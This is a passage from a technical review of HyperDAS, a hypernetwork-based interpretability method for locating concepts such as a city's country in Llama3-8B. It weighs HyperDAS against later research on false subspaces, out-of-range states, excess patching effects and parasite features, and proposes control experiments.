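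The punctuation at layer 29 is harder to judge. HyperDAS chooses it in structured prompts that open with a curly brace and then give the city's name and the attribute. Choosing punctuation after the name could be a real discovery, since the model may have copied information about the city there. But punctuation before the name cannot hold anything about the city, for the same reason the start marker cannot. Sun and colleagues give the opening brace as an example of the punctuation chosen but do not separate the two cases.

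There are two reasons to lean towards seeing this as a warning sign. First, HyperDAS still takes the value from the city's name in the counterfactual prompt at layer 29. If punctuation stored the country, it would probably be a good place to read the country from too. Second, the mask may be pushing HyperDAS towards odd positions. Llama3-8B has 32 layers, so by layer 29 much of the relevant information has probably reached the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. The mask rules out the end of the prompt because it comes after the mention of the attribute, so HyperDAS has to find an earlier token where a change can still affect the last few layers.

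A simple experiment would help to settle whether the model stores a city's country at the punctuation after the city's name. It would replace the model's hidden state at that punctuation with the state at the same punctuation after another city's name. If the model then outputs a different country, it does store the country there.

### A small linear subspace

HyperDAS uses a 128-dimensional subspace, about 3% of the dimensions in each hidden state. Sun and colleagues tried sizes from 32 to 2,048 dimensions. A large subspace tends to contain other attributes as well as the target. For the methods that Huang and colleagues tested, more dimensions generally raised the cause score and lowered the iso score.

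Because the directions are perpendicular and have length one, the patch also cannot move the base state h_base by more than the distance between it and the replacement value h̃. The patch adds RᵀR(h̃ − h_base) to the base state, and multiplying by RᵀR keeps the part of the difference that lies in the subspace and discards the rest. The hypernetwork can select which part of the difference to transfer, but it cannot add an arbitrary vector.

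*HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with several of the same authors, presents a simplified HyperDAS without this restriction. Its hypernetwork reads an instruction, such as a request to answer in C++ syntax, and outputs a vector to add to the model's state at every token. It needs no counterfactual prompt or subspace. The system was trained on about 16,000 instructions and tested on 500 new ones, and another language model graded its outputs from 0 to 2. On the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, it scored 0.93, against 1.09 for putting the instruction in the prompt. The best earlier steering method scored 0.63, even though it had trained on the instructions it was tested on. A version of HyperSteer without access to the prompt it was steering also scored 0.63.

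HyperSteer, a steering tool whose hypernetwork is closely related to HyperDAS's, can insert behaviour on demand, and it does this much better when it can fit the vector to the prompt. Inserting behaviour is the purpose of a steering tool, but HyperDAS needs to avoid it and relies largely on the restrictions on the patch to do so.

Those restrictions do not exclude the false subspaces described in the 2023 critique, which were also linear and often had only one dimension. The restrictions may exclude some true findings, however. Sun and colleagues cite evidence that models represent some concepts nonlinearly, and HyperDAS would miss those concepts.

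### New prompts, familiar entities

Sun and colleagues test HyperDAS on new prompts, so it cannot succeed by memorising sentences, but the entities in those prompts also appeared in its training data. They could have used a stricter test, the split by entity described in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for RAVEL*. The training part of that split has only 2,041 entries for cities, whereas HyperDAS trained on all 3,552 cities.

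Testing on new entities can reveal faults that testing on new prompts might not. When Huang and colleagues tested MDAS on unseen entities, the subspaces it had found in early layers of Llama2-7B failed to transfer, and the cause score became fairly high only from layer 8. HyperDAS's erratic choices at layer 7 would be an obvious place to apply the same test. The test matters more for HyperDAS than for MDAS, because a hypernetwork that recognises a city could learn which adjustment makes the model name that city's country.

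The size of HyperDAS's training set is some reassurance against false subspaces. Makelov and colleagues report that false subspaces have the strongest effect when the search overfits a small dataset, and they found that about 500 examples were enough to train DAS in the name-position experiment. HyperDAS trains on roughly 84,000 examples for cities alone.

Even if HyperDAS succeeded on new entities, the hypernetwork could be detecting the country of an unfamiliar city from Llama3-8B's states for the counterfactual prompt and choosing an adjustment that produces the right answer. HyperSteer's results on new instructions show that a hypernetwork can generalise well without locating anything in the model.

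### Dormant pathways

The safeguards deal with ordinary overfitting, at least to particular sentences, better than with the other two worries about DAS. The mask, the strict matching and the small subspace all make it harder for the hypernetwork to supply the answer itself. None of them tests whether a successful patch works through a pathway the model normally uses.

Symmetry comes closest to ruling out false concept subspaces. A start marker is a poor place to read a country from, so a version of HyperDAS that must treat the two prompts alike is unlikely to learn to write there. But symmetry constrains only the choice of tokens, so it would not rule out a direction that mixes a disconnected and a dormant part within a single token's state.

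Working in the residual stream also helps because, as Makelov and colleagues argued, signals cannot bypass a patch there. But this holds only for signals that stay at the patched token. Attention also moves information between tokens, so information about a city's country can move from the city's name to the end of the prompt without passing through the start marker or an opening brace. The protection therefore depends on patching a token that normally carries the information. Earlier research supports MDAS's fixed choice of token, but HyperDAS chooses whichever tokens lower the training loss, so there is less reason to expect the same protection.

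## What research from 2025 and 2026 implies for HyperDAS

Four papers published between July 2025 and November 2026 are relevant to what we can conclude from a successful search. They tested DAS and related methods but not HyperDAS, so applying their results to HyperDAS requires inferring from its design.

### Searches flexible enough to fit any network

DAS looks for concepts along straight directions in the state vector. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, removed that restriction. Their search passes the state through an invertible function, swaps part of the result between two prompts, and inverts the function to recover an ordinary state. They proved that if any invertible function is allowed, the search can match any network to any algorithm that solves the same task.

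The proof needs several assumptions, which the paper calls reasonable. The two most important are that each layer's state keeps all the information about the input, and that for every possible output, each layer has some state that produces it. Roughly speaking, the function can then identify the input from the state, calculate the hypothesised algorithm's answer, and put the network into a state that gives that answer, so a perfect match would reveal nothing about how the network works.

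Sutter and colleagues checked whether gradient descent can find such functions, returning to sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. They tested the hypothesis that the model represents the order of the names, using Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. They trained a neural network with up to eight layers as the function, and it reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy even on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. By contrast, the scores of ordinary DAS followed the largest model's own performance fairly closely over the course of its training, though they were sometimes higher.

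HyperDAS falls between these two kinds of search. Its patch is as linear as that of DAS, but a nonlinear network chooses the subspace based on both prompts. The theorem does not cover this arrangement, because it concerns a single function that the search applies to every state. That function can be anything, whereas the hypernetwork can change only one of 128 directions. But the hypernetwork has more information, because it has access to the base and counterfactual prompts together, while the function in the theorem converts each state separately. This kind of access made HyperSteer much more powerful.

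In the names experiment, the nonlinear search failed when the test sentences used names absent from training. Its perfect scores on random models therefore came from new sentences with names from training. Sun and colleagues also tested HyperDAS on new sentences with entities from training, so good scores on that test cannot show that HyperDAS found something in Llama3-8B. Running HyperDAS on a copy of Llama3-8B with random weights would be a useful check. That copy would contain no information about cities, so if HyperDAS could still make it output the right country, the information would have to come from the hypernetwork.

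### States outside the natural range

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, asked how often interventions put a network into states it would not reach on its own. Potts, who also worked on HyperDAS, is one of the four authors.

Their simplest example is a network whose natural states fill a disc of radius r, including the points (r, 0) and (0, r) on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from its centre. They prove that combining coordinates in this way eventually produces a state outside any shape other than a box whose sides line up with the axes.

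They then measured the effect in three common methods: adding the average difference between two groups of inputs, rebuilding states with a sparse autoencoder (a network that describes each state using a few learned features), and Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that also learns the size of the subspace. In all three, the altered states differed from natural ones more than natural states differ from one another.

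This does not make the methods invalid. Grant and colleagues consider a departure harmless to many claims if it does not affect later layers. It can be harmful if it activates a hidden pathway and so seems to confirm the hypothesis, or if it changes behaviour that the experiment does not test. They demonstrated the harmful cases in small artificial networks and stress that the harm depends on the researcher's claim.

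HyperDAS combines two states in the same way as the disc example. When it swaps between two city names in the middle layers, the mismatch is probably no worse than for DAS. But when it writes part of a city name's state into a punctuation mark at layer 29, the result seems much more likely to fall outside the normal range for punctuation.

Grant and colleagues also tried adding a term to the training loss that keeps altered states closer to natural ones. With Boundless DAS on a 7-billion-parameter language model, this term reduced the departures from natural states without lowering accuracy. A modified version helped interventions work on unfamiliar inputs in artificial tasks. They present the approach as a first step. HyperDAS also learns by gradient descent, so it could use a similar term, but the term would have to compare altered states with natural states at the same kind of token, because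 a state that is normal for "Paris" may be very abnormal for a curly brace.

### Effects larger than the whole state

Tanyel and Ayvaz found that patching a learned direction often has a larger effect than patching the whole state that contains it, and they traced most of the excess to the training objective. Whole-state patching involves no learning, so its effect shows what the model itself passes on from a given location.

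Suppose the states for two prompts differ by (1, 0), and the output rises by one for each unit added to either coordinate. Patching the whole state raises the output by 1. Patching only along the direction halfway in angle between (1, 0) and (1, 1) raises it by about 1.21, because the patch also changes the second coordinate, which did not differ between the prompts. Patching the rest of the state lowers the output by about 0.21, so the two effects still add up to 1. Now suppose the output depends only on the second coordinate. Patching the whole state does nothing, but patching along the diagonal (1, 1) raises the output by 0.5. This diagonal is the kind of false direction described in the 2023 critique, and it is an extreme case of the same geometry.

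Cross-entropy favours such directions because the loss keeps falling as the probability of the target answer rises towards 1. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks and 14 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They first patched the last state before the output, where patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as switching the whole prompt. DAS trained with cross-entropy exceeded that effect in 1,103 of 1,168 cases. They then tested thousands of locations inside six smaller models. Patching the whole state had no significant positive effect at 4,630 of these locations.

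Changing only the objective gave these results. The middle column gives typical effects as multiples of the whole-state effect, and the last column counts the locations where DAS had an effect that whole-state patching did not.

| Training objective | Last state before the output | Locations inside the models, out of 4,630 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.64 to 3.00 | 4,300 |
| Squared error, aimed at the effect of switching the prompt | about 1 (typically 3% off) | 4,354 |
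| Matching the counterfactual run's predictions | 0.91 to 1.06 | 3,720 |

The last objective comes from Bao and colleagues (2026), who argue that maximising the probability of an answer encourages overfitting. Their method, CDAS, keeps the DAS patch but trains it to reproduce the model's full set of next-token probabilities on the counterfactual prompt. In Tanyel and Ayvaz's tests, CDAS removed nearly all the excess just before the output. Inside the models, it still found effects at most of the locations where whole-state patching had none. Only training with a squared error against each location's whole-state effect brought the learned effects there close to the model's own.

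Most of the effects at those locations were small. With cross-entropy, half were below 4% of the effect of switching the prompt, and 90% were below 43%. Effects of that size would rarely change an answer, so they could not easily explain HyperDAS's high scores on cities or verbs.

HyperDAS trains with cross-entropy too, so it has the same incentive to exceed the whole state. It may also have more scope to do so. Let Δ be the difference between the two states and w the direction in which the output rises fastest. To a first approximation, the largest effect that any single direction can have on one pair of prompts is

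½ (w·Δ + |w| |Δ|)

DAS must use the same direction for every pair, so it will usually fall short of this maximum on many of them. HyperDAS can fit a separate direction to each pair, so it could come closer.

We cannot tell from HyperDAS's published scores whether its interventions change the model's output more than switching the prompt would. RAVEL counts right answers, so an intervention that makes the model far too confident in the right answer scores the same as one that barely produces it. Testing on new prompts does not expose the excess either, because it also occurs there. On RAVEL's test prompts, DAS exceeded the effect of switching the prompt in 223 of the 224 cases where Tanyel and Ayvaz had found that some direction could.

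Measuring the excess in HyperDAS would require a careful choice of comparison. Whole-state patching transfers every attribute, so it is a fair comparison only for the cause score. The version of HyperDAS without a subspace would not work instead, because it learned to do almost nothing. The comparison should also copy between corresponding tokens, because if HyperDAS writes from "Paris" to a comma, copying the whole state of "Paris" to that comma would be just as artificial.

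The CDAS objective would also need adapting. A RAVEL counterfactual prompt can be a sentence like "I love Paris", whose next-token probabilities have little to do with France. A better target would be the model's predictions for the base prompt with its city replaced, as in "Paris is in".

Even a large excess would not prove that HyperDAS had chosen the wrong subspace. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 that Makelov and colleagues consider largely faithful also has a larger effect than the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz say that their check measures the size of an effect, not whether the direction is correct.

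### Parasite features

A search can also go wrong by combining two directions that the model uses. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe cases in which the search joins a direction that separates inputs by some property to a direction that steers the output, although the model does not connect the two, and they call the result a parasite feature. Unlike the false directions in the 2023 critique, a parasite feature does not need a disconnected or dormant part, so patching may produce a state that the model often reaches with other inputs. A check for unnatural states could therefore miss it.

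Sutter and colleagues' main example uses English verbs, which agree with the subject's number but not its gender. They trained a search on Pythia 1B to produce a singular verb after subjects such as "the man" and a plural verb after subjects such as "the woman". No competent model of English should follow this rule. The search still found a feature that let the subject's gender control the verb, and the feature worked on test pairs outside the training data.

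Their search was slightly more flexible than DAS, which reads and writes along the same directions. Suppose the first coordinate of a state determines the verb, which is singular for negative values and plural for positive ones. The second coordinate records gender and doesn't affect the verb. "The man" has the state (−1, −1) and "the woman" has (−1, 1). If DAS patches from "the woman" into "the man", it raises the first coordinate most by patching along the diagonal. This adds (1, 1) and gives (0, 0), just short of a plural. A search that reads along one direction and writes along another can take the full gender difference of 2 and add (2, 2), which gives (1, 1) and a plural verb.

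DAS would succeed here too if the gender values were −3 and 3. Sutter and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for DAS under a similar condition, that inputs differ more along the separating direction than states normally range along the steering direction. In practice, DAS had some success with the gender rule but was less consistent than the more flexible search. In GPT-2 Medium, the two did about equally well, and Sutter and colleagues leave open whether DAS was finding parasite features there.

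Nobody would believe the gender rule, but their other main test used a plausible hypothesis from the MIB benchmark, that Llama-3.1-8B represents whether to carry a one when adding two-digit numbers. If a search has found this variable, replacing its value in 27 + 64 with its value in 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. DAS could not find such a variable, but the more flexible search could. It could also use the carry to shift answers by any amount from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy, which no sensible account of addition would predict.

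Sutter and colleagues then removed the two-dimensional subspace the search had found. The model's accuracy at addition was 98.8% afterward, compared with 99.1% before and an average of 99.12% after removing random subspaces of the same size. The model evidently doesn't need the subspace to add. This is strong evidence that it doesn't normally use the subspace either, but they acknowledge that models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so it isn't proof.

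For any one pair of prompts, HyperDAS reads and writes along the same directions, as DAS does, but the stricter condition may not protect it because that condition assumes one direction for all pairs. In the gender example, suppose the two states also differ by 2 in each of eight other coordinates that do not affect the verb, and that the signs of these differences vary from pair to pair. The states are then 6 apart. A direction fitted to this pair can use the whole distance to add 3 to the coordinate that determines the verb, which is more than enough for a plural. No fixed direction could do this for every pair, but HyperDAS could in principle, because it can choose a direction for each pair.

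It is unknown whether HyperDAS learns to do this. The published ablation suggests a rough limit on the effect for cities, where HyperDAS lost only 6.3 points when it could not fit the subspace to the prompts. RAVEL is also harder to pass with a parasite feature than a rule with two outcomes, because a feature for a city's country would have to steer the model to the right one of many countries. That is a serious obstacle for a fixed direction, but less of one for a hypernetwork that has seen all the cities in training. The iso score adds little protection, since a parasite feature that steers only answers about countries would not change answers about language.

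### Controls that would suit HyperDAS

The removal test would be the most informative of these controls for HyperDAS. A researcher would delete the subspace HyperDAS chose for a city's country, at the token it chose, and ask the model for the country with no other intervention. If the model relies on that subspace, deleting it should reduce accuracy more than deleting a random 128-dimensional subspace does. If accuracy hardly changes, HyperDAS has probably found a way to control the answer that the model does not normally use. A drop in accuracy would be harder to interpret if the chosen token is punctuation or a start marker, because deleting part of the state there might disrupt the model for unrelated reasons.

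Random subspaces are also a useful baseline for patching, and Muratore and Mathis used them this way. For HyperDAS, the fairest baseline would keep its choice of tokens and replace only the subspace with a random one. This would separate the benefit of choosing good tokens from the benefit of finding the right directions.

Transfer tests, like the one that DAS failed in Pythia 1B, address a different weakness. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the extra effect DAS had over whole-state patching often disappeared when the test sentences were constructed differently. HyperDAS can adjust to each prompt, so it might pass a transfer test by finding a new way to steer the model each time. A better test would be to compute the vector v with HyperDAS for one pair of cities and reuse it on another pair, with the same attribute. If the country has its own subspace in Llama3-8B, v should work almost as well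 on the second pair. A sharp drop would mean that HyperDAS had fitted the subspace to the particular cities.
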